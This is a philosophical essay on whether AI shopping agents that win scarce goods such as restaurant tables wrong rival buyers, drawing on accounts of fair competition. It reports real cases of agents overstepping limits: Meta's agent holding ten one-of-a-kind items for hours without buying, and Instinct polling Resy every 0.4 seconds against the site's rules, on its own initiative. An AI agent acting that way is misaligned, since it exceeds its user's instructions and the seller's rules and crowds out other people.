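# Permissible competition and wrongful displacement when an AI agent wins a scarce good

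## Losing a scarce good and being wronged

A good is scarce when fewer people can have it than want it at the price asked. Concert tickets, driving-test appointments, limited runs of shoes and tables at a popular restaurant are all scarce. Suppose a restaurant releases ten tables for a Saturday night and a hundred people want one. One of them uses an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks such as searching, booking and buying for a person (its user). The agent watches the booking page and books a table the moment the ten appear. Nine other people get tables, and the remaining ninety miss out.

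Whether any of the ninety has a complaint against the user is a question about fair competition, and most of that question is older than software. People have long won scarce things by being faster, waiting longer, knowing more, finding a gap in the rules or pretending to be several people. Philosophers have based accounts of fair winning on the rules of the contest, the consent of the entrants, and fair play among them, and all of these accounts presuppose a difference between losing and being wronged.

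### Worse off, harmed, wronged

Suppose that the user would have come fortieth when booking by hand. The agent got the user into the first ten, which pushed the person who would have come tenth into eleventh place. That person was displaced, meaning that someone else got a good that this person would otherwise have got. The other eighty-nine losers are no worse off because of the agent, since they would have missed out anyway, though any of them may blame it. If the user would have come sixth by hand, the agent would have displaced nobody.

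Whether displacement harms the loser depends on what one means by harm. On a broad view, people are harmed whenever they are left worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the diner in eleventh place suffers a small harm. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), defined harm more narrowly as a setback to a person's interests, which a passing disappointment need not be. Missing a dinner would usually be only a disappointment, but missing a driving test when a job depends on the licence would be a harm. On either view, harm depends on what the loss does to the loser, so one can establish it without knowing how the winner won.

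Wronging someone means breaching a duty owed to them. This can happen without harm, as when someone reads a friend's diary, puts it back and never mentions it. An applicant who loses a badly needed job to a better candidate is harmed, but the candidate has not wronged them. In the restaurant case, if the user had got the table with a forged invitation, the eighty-nine people whom the agent did not displace might still complain that they were denied an honest contest. That complaint may be valid even though the forgery did not deprive them of a table.

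The important words in the definition are "to them". If a restaurant manager promises Ana a table by the window, the manager owes that table to Ana, who can insist on it or release the manager from the promise. If the manager gives the table away, Ana has a grievance and a claim to some apology. A passer-by may think badly of the manager but has no claim to enforce or waive. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave this relation its standard legal form in 1913, when he treated one person's claim and another person's duty as the same relation described from each person's side. Some duties, perhaps including the duty not to waste water in a drought, seem to be owed to nobody in particular.

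Not everyone who benefits from a duty has a claim to it. If the manager promises Ana to look after her mother, the mother benefits, but Ana received the promise and only Ana can release the manager from it. Sellers' rules often work the same way. Suppose the restaurant allows one table per customer and the agent takes two. The rule helps the other diners, but the user agreed to it with the restaurant. A rough test is to ask whose permission would settle the matter. If the owner says two tables are fine, and nobody else then has any ground for objecting, the user owed the duty only to the owner. If the other diners still have a grievance, the user owed something to them too.

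### Mill on disappointed competitors

The classic argument that losers have no general complaint comes from chapter 5 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may interfere with a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Competition is awkward for that principle because nearly every winner leaves somebody worse off. Mill answered that damage to others is necessary to justify interference but not always sufficient.

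Mill argues that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination, or who wins any object that two people want, gains from others' loss, wasted effort and disappointment. He thinks bad institutions cause many of these conflicts, but that some would arise under any institutions. People in general are better off, in his view, if each pursues what they want without being deterred by what the losers will suffer. Society therefore recognises "no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared this kind of suffering. It intervenes only when the winner has used means that it would be against the general interest to allow, namely fraud, treachery and force.

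Mill denies a right not to lose, but his exceptions leave room for a right not to lose *by fraud*. They do not quite establish that right, because Mill bases them on the general interest and not on anything the winner owes the loser. A reader could accept the whole passage and still hold that the cheat answers to society and has no separate obligation to the person in eleventh place.

The restaurant case can illustrate the exceptions. Booking under invented names looks like fraud, a waiter who tells a friend the secret release time commits a small treachery, and flooding the booking site until nobody else can load it comes close to force. An agent that gets the table just by being quick or patient does none of these things.

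Mill's argument may not apply to every competition. Its main premise is that open competition serves everyone in the long run, which is plausible in his own examples, where candidates study harder and the public gets better officials. But a race for ten restaurant tables doesn't create more tables, and the effort people put into refreshing a page benefits no one else. A defender of Mill can answer that the premise concerns competition as a general practice, and that policing every small race would take more effort than the races waste. Mill's aside about bad institutions also suggests that if the race is wasteful, the fault may lie in how the restaurant gives out its tables, in which case the losers should complain to the restaurant.

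### How sellers share out too little

A seller who uses price gives the good to whoever will pay most. If the restaurant raises its price until only ten people still want a table, the tables stop being scarce at that price. Selling by price is meant to reward willingness to pay, which depends on how much people want the good and how much money they have. It invites buyers to outbid one another and look for a cheaper seller. If the seller sets the price below what some people would pay, it also invites buying for resale.

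People who lose out in a market seldom feel that another buyer has wronged them. In *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) report the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's explanation that when nobody in particular set the price, a person with a grievance has no one to direct it at. They add that this no longer holds when software sets prices, because somebody chose how the software works.

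Many sellers deliberately keep the price low, to keep fans loyal or because they run a public service, so something other than money has to decide who gets the good. A queue gives it to those who wait, which favours people with time to spare, and the hours they spend waiting go to nobody, whereas money would go to the seller. A queue also gives people a reason to come early, pay a stand-in, save places for friends and push in. It has a natural limit, since a person can stand in only one place at a time.

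Selling online to whoever comes first looks like a queue but lacks that limit. The site gives the good to the first request that reaches it after the release. Sellers like the method because it is cheap and treats every request alike, and the idea is that the keenest buyers will be there on time. In practice, it rewards speed at the moment of release and persistence in checking for cancellations that come back on sale. This encourages buyers to get fast connections, save their payment details and learn the release time in advance. It also encourages the use of bots, which are programs that use a website automatically, with or without an AI model inside. Many bots work by polling, which means repeatedly checking a site for availability. Most people give up within the hour, while a program can continue for weeks at almost no cost.

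A lottery suits a seller who thinks that all entrants have an equal claim, because speed and spare time don't improve anyone's odds. The obvious remaining way to improve one's odds is to enter more than once under different identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Each extra entry slightly lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so no loser can identify a table that they would otherwise have won.

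When the stakes are high, an official or committee may allocate a scarce good by need or merit, as hospitals do with donated organs and universities do with places. These methods are meant to favour the person the good will help most or the person who has done most to earn it. They give candidates a reason to become better qualified, as their designers hope, but also to exaggerate, pay for coaching and forge evidence.

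Sellers combine these methods, for example by drawing lots for the right to join an online sale and then limiting how many tickets each person may buy. How much a tactic helps can depend heavily on the method. A fast connection is useless in a lottery, and a second identity gains a bidder little in a simple auction.

### Who might have a complaint

The seller is the most obvious candidate for the wronged party. It wrote the rules, the user usually accepted them to open an account, and it bears the cost of automated traffic and unused bookings.

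The rival buyers who go without have normally made no agreement with the user, so any duty the user owes them must come from somewhere else, and the accounts of fair winning disagree about where. A rival can also lose the chance to buy something that nobody else buys. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* described a test by the technology site The Verge on The RealReal, a luxury resale shop that lets a shopper reserve an item for twenty minutes. Meta's agent kept renewing its reservations on ten one-of-a-kind products for hours and bought none of them. In the meantime, the shop could not sell them to other shoppers.

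The public also has an interest in the scheme, including people who were not in that day's contest. Next month's learner drivers, for example, have an interest in a booking system that an ordinary person can still use. If enough people game it, honest applicants stop trusting it, and the operator may replace it with something slower or more expensive for everyone. It is harder to say that a winner *wrongs* the public, because the public is not a particular person. Perhaps the winner owes restraint to each member of it, or perhaps the duty is more like the duty not to waste water in a drought, which is not owed to anyone in particular.

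### What agents can do for a buyer in late 2026

Ticket touts have used bots for years, but ordinary diners had no easy way to have software book a table for them. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a consumer agent that is free for most uses. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that has its own browser on a cloud computer, fills in forms, negotiates, keeps working after the user has closed the app, and asks for approval before making a purchase. Users can link it to Ticketmaster and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. It can then suggest a concert or a table unprompted and book it after one click, as the Oman Observer reported in *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*. OpenAI sells a rival called Dots for $100 a month, and Anthropic has been testing one called Duet.

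The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks* describes a real case that closely resembles the example of the ten tables. A journalist asked the agents Muse and Dots to get any table at Sun Moon Studio, a twelve-seat restaurant in Oakland, California, where other people had always taken every slot first. Both agents failed repeatedly. Then Dots reported that it had reached the confirmation screen for a table in late November.

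Agents still often fail at ordinary shopping. When Reuters tested Muse in November, it bought five presents within a $200 budget but got stuck eleven times when finalising purchases, partly because some shops, including Amazon, block agents (*Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, 2026). The payments company Visa set shopping tasks for 22 AI models, and they failed in about 43% of attempts, according to Realtid's Swedish report *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*.

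How common agents are depends on what one counts. In a survey by the software company Salesforce, 31% of consumers had tried a personal agent but only 8% had let AI buy something for them, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026). Reuters gives the 8% as a figure for American shoppers, but the sample seems to have been wider. The Greek financial paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Η AI θα επηρεάσει αγορές αξίας 75,8 δισ. δολαρίων* (2026), describes more than 2,500 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In a separate survey in China, 39% had bought something through an agent. Agents' share of transactions is much smaller, at 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide, according to an estimate by the consultancy Bain cited in Realtid.

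Growth from that small base has been very fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts the orders that agents themselves placed with merchants who use Forter, a fraud-prevention company. The count for November 26 to 30, 2026 was 197 times its level in the 2025 peak season. This covers only one company's network, and the multiple is so large partly because agents bought so little the year before. It is still a more direct measure of agent buying than the 91% rise in AI traffic on Cyber Monday in Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), which counts people who reached a shop by clicking a link in an AI tool, many of whom then did their own buying.

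Forter also found that 80% of agents' orders in the week of November 23 went through stores' ordinary pages, up from 15% in early September. The rest went through special channels that stores open for agents. On the ordinary pages, an agent browses, fills in the forms and pays as a person would, and competes directly with human shoppers.

None of these figures covers scarce goods separately, so nobody can yet say how many tables or tickets agents have taken from people who would otherwise have had them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) raise the related question of whether, in markets that match people with one another, agents searching on everyone's behalf will cause enough congestion to cancel the savings from easier search. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported when Muse appeared that services were preparing for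 large numbers of agents persistently trying to get tickets and other goods, and that the restaurant-booking service Resy had said it would delete the accounts of people who use such agents.

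## Three accounts of when winning is fair

If Resy deletes the account of a diner who booked through an agent, that is between the diner and Resy. Whether the diner also wrongs the other people who wanted the table depends on what makes a win fair, and philosophers have given three main answers. On the rules-of-the-game account, a win wrongs the losers only if it breaks the rules of the contest. On the consent account, losers have no complaint about risks they accepted by entering. On the fair-play account, a person who benefits from other people's restraint under a shared scheme owes them the same restraint. Philosophers developed these accounts mostly in writing about sport, business and the duty to obey the law, and some of their arguments apply better than others to restaurant tables and tickets.

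### The rules of the game

Albert Carr gave the rules account its best-known modern defence in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968). He compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing a friend out of a winning hand, because bluffing is part of the game. Carr wrote that business has "the impersonal character of a game" (quoted in Lee 2006, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). He therefore thought that people should judge a business bluff by the standards of business, not those of private life.

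Applied to scarce goods, Carr's reasoning gives this argument:

1. People who compete for a scarce good are taking part in a contest with its own rules.
2. Within a contest, a move that the rules allow does not wrong the other entrants, even if the same move would be wrong elsewhere.
3. Therefore, a winner who kept to the rules has not wronged the losers.

The conclusion is easy to apply, because anyone can check what the winner did against the rules. But it depends on the doubtful claim that rules can make an otherwise wrong move permissible. Lee (2006), in *The Poker Analogy (Carr)*, asks what makes bluffing acceptable in poker and whether business has the same feature. One plausible answer is that poker players chose to play, knew about the bluffing and could have stayed at home. If that is what excuses the bluff, the players' consent justifies it, and the rules matter only as a record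 of what they agreed to.

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the American political philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000) argues that rules never make an act morally permissible by themselves, because people can write rules for anything. The rules of politics may allow a candidate to smear an opponent, for example, but the smear may still be wrong. The book is about people such as lawyers and campaign strategists, who harm others as part of their job. Its main example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, then served the Revolution that beheaded him, and then executed the members of each political faction as it fell. Sanson performed the role well throughout, but that does not show that the executions were right.

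Applbaum also argues that a promise to a client cannot make it permissible to wrong a third person. In the imaginary country of Badland, everyone deceives and manipulates for their own gain. In neighbouring Roland, people do the same things to one another, but always on behalf of a client, and they take pride in their loyalty. The victims are no better off in Roland. The same reasoning should apply to AI agents. If it would be wrong for a user to book under a false name, it is no better for the user to have an agent do it.

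A defender of the rules account therefore needs a moral reason for letting competitors harm one another. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), finds one in the benefits that competition brings to people outside it. Suppose that a town holds a running race, and the most gifted runner will win whether nobody trains or everybody trains for three hours a day. The runners would do better to agree not to train and save the time, but spectators would then see a worse race. Similarly, shops would all earn more if none of them cut prices, but when they compete, customers pay less and everyone can tell from the resulting prices how scarce goods are.

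If competitors may hurt one another because outsiders benefit, they may not use tactics that destroy that benefit. In Heath's example, Hungarian paprika makers in 1994 ground old lead paint into the spice to improve its colour. Their rivals had to do the same to keep up, and the country suffered an epidemic of lead poisoning. Heath also condemns the use of loopholes, which are moves that a rule's wording allows but its purpose forbids. For example, athletes without asthma can take asthma drugs to breathe better because officials cannot easily tell them from athletes who have it. A competitor whose rivals play dirty has at most an excuse for joining in, not a justification. The same applies to a user who defends using a bot by saying that everyone else already has one.

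Heath's theory supports a race for restaurant tables less well than it supports price competition. When buyers compete by offering more money, the higher price encourages suppliers to produce more. A race at a fixed price doesn't, which was also the difficulty for Mill. A defender could answer that the race is an easy way to find the people keen enough to turn up on time. That would justify setting an alarm, but it would not obviously justify using an agent that books for someone who had half forgotten about the restaurant.

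Even when a contest is very beneficial, the losers are left worse off while the benefit goes largely to others. Heath concedes that this treats competitors partly as instruments. Like Mill's defence of competition, the argument may show that society should permit a contest without showing that its losers have no claim against the winner. Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, objects that it matters morally whether people take on a risk voluntarily. Someone who has to earn a living cannot decline to compete for work as easily as a runner can decline to race.

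### Written rules, conventions and principles

Calling the use of a loophole wrong implies that a contest has unwritten rules, and philosophers of sport have argued for decades about whether such rules exist. Formalists hold that the written rules define a game, so a player who deliberately breaks them is no longer playing it and cannot win. The Philosophers' Magazine mocks this view by imagining someone explaining it to the Irish football team, which missed a World Cup after France's Thierry Henry handled the ball. France plainly won despite the handball. But some rules do seem to define the game, since a player who shot the referee and carried the ball over the line would not have won at football.

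In "The Ethos of Games" (1981), the philosopher Fred D'Agostino argued that every game has an ethos, the unofficial conventions by which players and referees apply the written rules. Basketball's rulebook forbids most bodily contact, but players bump into one another constantly, and referees penalise only contact that affects play. In a strategic foul, a player openly breaks a rule and accepts the penalty because the advantage outweighs it. People who defend such fouls also appeal to the game's ethos, according to Imbrišević's *The Strategic Foul and Contract Law* (2018).

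Online sales have conventions of this kind. A ticket site's terms may forbid "automated tools", but nobody objects to a browser that fills in the buyer's address. But conventions are an uncertain guide to what is fair. Ticket touts may consider bots normal while fans hate them, and it is unclear whose convention should count. Conventions also take time to form, and Meta's Muse had been available for only about three months by December 2026.

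Other philosophers, including Robert Simon and J. S. Russell, look for the principles that best explain why a game has the rules it has. Russell's best-known example is an 1887 baseball game in which a Louisville player who had just scored turned and jostled the Brooklyn catcher so that a teammate could score too. The rules forbade base runners to interfere with fielders, but this player had stopped being a base runner when he crossed the plate. The umpire disallowed the second run anyway, reasoning that allowing it would lead to wrestling matches at home plate. No written rule covered the case and no convention had yet formed, but the umpire could work out the purpose of the existing rule.

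*A functional analysis of cheating and corruption in sports* (MacRae, 2023) similarly defines cheating as breaking a sport's norms to get an unearned victory, which defeats the contest's purpose. Rosie Ruiz did this in the 1980 Boston Marathon, when she joined the race less than a mile from the finish and held the women's title for about a week. The philosopher Oliver Leaman had argued that if both sides are free to cheat, cheating is just another skill and the contest remains fair. MacRae replies that fairness is only one of the things a contest should preserve. If both teams injure each other's best player, they are still evenly matched, but the game no longer shows who plays better. In the same way, if every diner had an equally fast booking agent, nobody would have an unfair advantage, but the race for tables would no longer pick out the keenest diners, if that was its purpose.

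Principles are harder to identify than written rules. Simon and another philosopher of sport, Warren Fraleigh, disagree about strategic fouls although both look beyond the rulebook. Morgan explains in *Competition and Fair Play* that Simon thinks a team may choose to commit some fouls and accept the penalty. Fraleigh objects that strategic fouls let secondary skills, such as taking free throws, decide games that the sport's central skills should decide. Resy's users could similarly disagree about whether losing an account is a consequence they may choose to accept for using an agent or a punishment for doing something forbidden. The purpose of a sale is also often less clear than that of a sport. An agent that books instantly helps a restaurant that only wants to fill its tables, but frustrates one that wants to give every diner a similar chance.

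### Consent

If poker players may bluff one another because they chose to play, perhaps the choice is what matters. The consent account takes this view:

1. People who freely accept a known risk have no complaint when it comes about.
2. People who enter a contest for a scarce good know that somebody else may get it, and they enter freely.
3. Therefore, the losers have no complaint about losing in the ways they accepted.

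Boxing is the clearest case. *Good Violence, Bad Violence* (Nguyen and Zagal, 2016) describes the philosopher Steven Weimer's version of the account, in which two boxers make a kind of trade: each wants to test their skill and agrees to be the other's opponent. In the ring, a punch that would be an assault in the street is part of what the boxers promised each other.

As it stands, the argument protects winners but gives losers no ground for complaint. A diner who never agreed to compete with agents has not accepted the risk of losing to one, but this means the agent's user wronged the diner only if beating people requires their permission. Nguyen and Zagal come close to saying that it does, because they treat any attempt to frustrate another person's plans as a mild form of violence that needs something to redeem it. Mill would say that no permission is necessary, because he denied that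 disappointed competitors have a general right to be spared.

Buyers rarely tell one another what they agree to, so their consent has to be tacit, inferred from their conduct. What a competitor tacitly accepts may depend on who enforces the rules. The philosopher Steffen Borge, whose argument Morgan summarises, defends the goal that Diego Maradona scored with his hand for Argentina against England in 1986. Borge holds that professional players agree to try to win and leave enforcement to the referee. In a park game without a referee, players also agree to police themselves, so Maradona would have had to own up. On this reasoning, a ticket site that screens for bots resembles a professional match, and a user may try whatever gets past the screening. A paper sign-up sheet at a community centre is more like the park game. But Borge's argument requires all the players to understand the arrangement,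 and many people who queue for tickets online don't know how the site enforces its rules.

The philosopher John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who lives in a country, or even travels on its roads, tacitly consents to its government. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), the classic attack on tacit consent, David Hume replied that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next has no real choice about staying. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and who doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

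Hume argues that taking part shows consent only if a person could reasonably have stayed out. Anyone who doesn't want to compete for a table at a fashionable restaurant can eat elsewhere, but a learner driver whose job depends on a licence has to compete for a test appointment, usually from a single official body. Logging on is therefore little evidence of which tactics the learner accepts from others. The consent account gets weaker as the alternatives get worse, so it is weak in contests for necessities, where losing also does the most harm.

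A practice is not fair just because everyone knows about it. In a passage Heath quotes, Applbaum observes that a used-car buyer may fully expect the dealer to lie about the car's defects, but that this does not entitle the dealer to lie. Similarly, fans who expect to lose tickets to touts' bots have not agreed to lose them that way.

Expectation does at least make consent possible, since rivals cannot accept a tactic they have never heard of. Nguyen and Zagal discuss a strong chess player who dishonestly lowers their online rating in order to play beginners. The beginners agreed to play chess, but only against someone of their own standard. Yet nobody who enters a contest can expect to know every tactic in advance. A chess player who loses to a new opening has no complaint, because surprises of that kind are part of chess. Whether a loser consented therefore depends on how broadly we describe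 what they accepted. Diners racing to book a table accepted losing to an agent if they accepted that somebody might be faster, but not if they accepted only that another person might click faster. The consent account does not settle which description is right, and that is what the parties disagree about in most disputes about agents.

A defender can narrow the account so that consent excuses a tactic only where people can easily do without the good and the seller has told them what they may face. This would still cover many contests. If a restaurant announced on its booking page that agents were welcome, it would remove a complaint that its customers might otherwise have. The same announcement from the only office that offers driving tests would not remove the complaint, because learners would have to book there anyway.

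Nguyen and Zagal argue that even full consent is not enough to make competition good for the person who loses. Following the philosopher Bernard Suits, they say that people play games for the sake of the struggle. A chess opponent who tries to stop me winning gives me the difficulty I came for, and little else in my life depends on the result. Diners racing to book a restaurant table want the table and get nothing from reloading a page, so the race does nothing for those who lose, even though their consent may remove their complaint.

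### Fair play

Rival buyers have usually made no agreement with one another. The fair-play account explains how they could owe one another something anyway. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sketched it in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), and the American philosopher John Rawls developed it in "Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play" (1964). Applied to competition, it runs:

1. When people keep to common rules at some cost to themselves, and this produces a benefit, anyone who takes the benefit owes them the same restraint.
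2. Some winners take a benefit that their rivals' restraint produces, without showing that restraint themselves.
3. Therefore, those winners wrong the rivals who held back.

Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, illustrates the idea with a railway that has ticket machines but no barriers or inspectors. A passenger who boards without paying wrongs the other passengers by using a service that exists because they pay. Tosi gives five conditions for such an obligation. The scheme must have rules and be reasonably just, the person must have accepted its benefits, the benefits must be real, and cooperation must burden the participants. The person can meet the obligation only by following the scheme's rules, much as a person can keep an agreement only by doing what it says.

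The American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose your neighbours set up a public-address system. They draw up a rota of all 365 adults, including you, and each person spends a day playing records, telling stories and reading the news. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought it obvious that you need not give up your day. In his view, other people cannot put you in their debt by doing you favours you never requested.

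A. John Simmons replied in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that receiving a benefit is different from accepting it. The person at the window receives the music, which would fill the street whatever they did. Simmons contrasts them with a neighbour who refuses to help villagers dig a well, then sneaks out at night to draw water. The neighbour has gone out of their way to take the benefit, and owes the villagers something. When people cannot avoid a benefit, Simmons thinks they accept it only if they know it comes from a cooperative scheme and consider it worth what they would have to contribute.

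George Klosko, another American political philosopher, defended the principle differently in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992). Klosko argued that receiving a benefit can create an obligation even if the recipient has not accepted it, provided that the good is something anyone needs for an acceptable life, is worth the burden it places on the recipient, and comes from a scheme that shares its burdens fairly. National defence and public order meet these conditions but entertainment over a loudspeaker does not, so Klosko can agree with Nozick about the neighbourhood and still hold that people owe it to their fellow citizens to obey the law.

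Nozick's objection has little force against someone trying to get a scarce good, since a person who sends an agent to book a table has sought the benefit. Simmons's requirement of knowledge is harder to meet. A user may not know that the agent loads the booking page thousands of times an hour, or that the page works only because other people don't do the same. Such a user has probably not knowingly taken advantage of anyone, but a user who finds out and carries on does not have that defence.

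A more serious problem is that the other buyers may not be restraining themselves at all. Most people who book by hand click as fast as they can, rather than holding back out of respect for a shared rule. If they have given nothing up, they don't meet Tosi's condition that cooperation must involve some sacrifice, and an agent's user owes them nothing under this principle. Agents that are free to use, such as Muse, could gradually change this by increasing the number of people who could use an agent but choose not to because the rules forbid it. An agent's user might owe restraint to those people, but still not to people who book by hand because they have never heard of agents or don't trust them.

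A sale may count as a shared scheme in the relevant sense even though the restaurant runs it for profit and the diners did not design it together. Passengers do not design a railway either, yet Tosi holds that each owes it to the others to pay, because each benefits when the others keep to the rules. A purchase limit that buyers generally obey, and blame one another for breaking, could create similar debts among buyers. A limit that nobody takes seriously would not, and neither would a badly unjust scheme, although Tosi notes that most defenders of fair play require only that a scheme be reasonably fair.

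### When the contest itself is at fault

These accounts are about how competitors behave, but Waheed Hussain (2020) argues in *Pitting People Against Each Other* that a contest's design can also mistreat the people in it, even if everyone competes fairly. Suppose two patients need a kidney, only one is available, and the hospital could either hold a lottery or give the kidney to the winner of a tennis match. One patient will go without in either case, but the tennis match makes each patient try to save themselves by beating the other, whereas neither can influence the lottery. Hussain says the institution creates this rivalry, even though the shortage is natural.

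Hussain's main example is a physics department with two junior professors. Under its original policy, each gets a permanent post if their work is good enough, and each has a 50% chance. The department then decides to give a post only to whichever of them does the more important work. Each still has a 50% chance, and the department judges them by the same relevant standards as before, so the new policy is not unfair in the usual sense. But now every paper one publishes makes the other more likely to lose a career, and each has a strong reason to ignore what this does to a colleague. Hussain calls this estrangement, and thinks it is wrong for an institution to give people serious reasons for it when they ought to care about one another's success.

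The argument applies only to contests for important goods, within groups that people cannot easily leave. A casual game of tennis is acceptable, and so presumably is a race for a restaurant table. A public body is harder to defend when it makes citizens race one another for something they need in order to work. Hussain suggests that the body could either distribute the good without rivalry, such as by lottery or by need, or lower the stakes by guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum.

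Kendall, in *The more the merrier*, objects that Hussain's conclusion depends on there being only two rivals. Kendall argues that when about a hundred people compete, each can have almost complete solidarity with each of the others. The objection has some force, since in a large booking race one person's success makes little difference to any particular rival. Hussain would probably reply that the problem remains even when rivals are numerous and distant. In Hussain's example of a job market on which people's health care depends, competitors never meet most of the people they defeat but still have to disregard the harm to them.

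Heath (2025) makes a different criticism in *Hussain on the Market*, which is about Hussain's later book on capitalism, *Living with the Invisible Hand*. Heath argues that a moral complaint about an economic system is only a lament about the human condition unless some feasible alternative would avoid the problem without creating worse ones. This test is hard for a critic of markets in general to pass, but much easier for a critic of one booking system, since the operator could often hold a lottery instead.

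Hussain's complaint is against whoever designed the contest. The theory doesn't cover how people should behave within a badly designed one, so a learner driver who loses a test slot could have a grievance against the authority but none against the person who got the slot. It also doesn't follow that a bad contest entitles anyone to cheat, because the other entrants have to compete in it too.

### One case, three verdicts

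Under the rules account, the fairness of a win depends on whether the winner broke a rule of the contest. Under the consent account, it depends on whether the particular loser freely accepted the risk of losing in that way. Under the fair-play account, it depends on whether the winner took advantage of restraint that the loser showed and the winner did not.

The three accounts can lead to three different answers. Suppose a park rents out twenty lakeside cabins and opens its August bookings at eight o'clock on the first of February. Its only rule is one cabin per household. The booking site crashes if too many people keep reloading it, so regular visitors have agreed on an online forum to load the page once and wait. A park ranger has warned on the forum that some visitors now use AI agents. Priya has read all this. Her agent reloads the page five times a second and gets her a cabin.

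Tom and Lena both go without. Tom reads the forum and knew about the agents. He tried anyway, and kept to the agreement about reloading. Lena is new to the park and has never seen the forum. She did not realize she might be competing with software, and she reloaded the page by hand as fast as she could.

On the rules account, neither of them has a complaint, because Priya took one cabin and the park has no rule about agents or reloading. If shared conventions also count as rules, then Priya broke the rules if the forum's agreement is a convention of the contest, but not if it is a private arrangement among the regulars.

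On the consent account, Tom has no complaint. He knew he might lose to an agent, and he could have taken his holiday somewhere else. Lena accepted the risk that other people would be quicker, but not the risk of racing a program she had no reason to expect. If you wrong someone by beating them in a way they have not accepted, then Priya has wronged Lena.

The fair-play account reverses these two verdicts. Priya's agent could reload the page five times a second only because Tom and the other regulars were holding back, which kept the site up. She knew this and took advantage of it, so she owed Tom the same restraint. She owed Lena no restraint because Lena was not holding back.

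## Speed and persistence: an AI agent tries to book a table

Priya is invented, but in 2026 a real venture capitalist's agent behaved much like hers. He wanted a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a Manhattan steakhouse that takes bookings through Resy, and gave the job to Instinct. NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* describes Instinct as an invite-only AI assistant that people text or call. According to the Israeli news site ynet, the agent sent Resy about 200 requests an hour and checked every 0.4 seconds when new tables came out. Resy blocked the investor's account, which he discovered only when he tried to book a different meal with his parents. Resy later restored the account but said it does not let outside bots use its system.

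Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, quotes CNN as saying the agent was searching "hundreds of times every hour of the day". Jackson dates the ban to August, while ynet puts the episode in September. The agent seems to have set its own pace, since the investor had only asked for a table. He didn't get one, so the agent displaced nobody. The case still matters because an agent searching that often could displace other diners if the site let it run.

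Resy lets people book its American restaurants inside ChatGPT, and it has a similar connection to Claude, which looks up available tables when a user asks and can then book one. Resy restricts other agents because of security and the load on its systems, Inc. Russia reports. The investor was not the only person affected by this policy. The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов* reports that sources at Resy told The Guardian they had to block many accounts whose bots were trying to get tables at 4 Charles.

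### What the agent gains by checking so often

An agent that checks for tables every 0.4 seconds makes 9,000 checks an hour. If a table appears at a random moment between two checks, the agent finds it after 0.2 seconds on average and 0.4 seconds at most. A person takes several seconds to reload the page, notice the table and click on it. The agent may lose some of that lead filling in the booking form, because software that works through a browser can be slow.

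Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, describes trying to book Julius' Castle in San Francisco through OpenTable when reservations opened at noon. Every table for a month was gone within about 90 seconds, and Barmann doubted that people had made all the bookings by hand. But a few thousand people waiting for noon can fill a month of tables that quickly without bots.

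The agent's advantage is much bigger for tables that come back after a cancellation. At 200 requests an hour, it checks every 18 seconds, so it finds a returned table after nine seconds on average. A person who checks once an hour takes half an hour on average and can't check while asleep.

Suppose that a returned table normally stays free for three minutes before somebody books it. A diner who checks hourly has a 5% chance of seeing it, since three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, while the agent is certain to see it. If the table suits its user, the agent will take it after about nine seconds, which cuts the diner's chance to 0.25%. A single agent does this only once, because it can stop when its user has a dinner booked, but many agents at once could do it every night.

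### What first come, first served is for

Whether these advantages are unfair depends partly on what the seller's method is meant to reward. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the American philosopher Michael Sandel contrasts the ethic of the queue, in which people wait their turn, with the ethic of the market, in which people get what they pay for. Sandel thinks neither should govern every good, but he worries that paying keeps replacing waiting.

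One of Sandel's examples is the free Shakespeare in New York's Central Park. People queue for hours for the tickets, and some New Yorkers paid stand-ins as much as $125 to queue in their place. Sandel objects that poorer people can't afford this and that it corrupts the event, which the theatre meant as a gift to the whole city.

An AI agent is like a very cheap stand-in. The objection about money has less force against an agent that is free to use, though Jackson suspects that searching as hard as the investor's agent did would take a premium subscription. The objection about corruption applies only to a good that its owner wanted to share out equally, which describes free Shakespeare tickets much better than a table at a fashionable steakhouse.

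The philosophers Tyler John and Joseph Millum go further than Sandel and deny that waiting has any moral importance in itself. In "First Come, First Served?" (2020), mainly about health and social policy, they argue that being first in a queue does not by itself give anyone a right to the good. They do think people have a duty of fairness not to cut into a queue if it is sufficiently just, but this duty comes from the shared arrangement, not from the hours someone has spent waiting.

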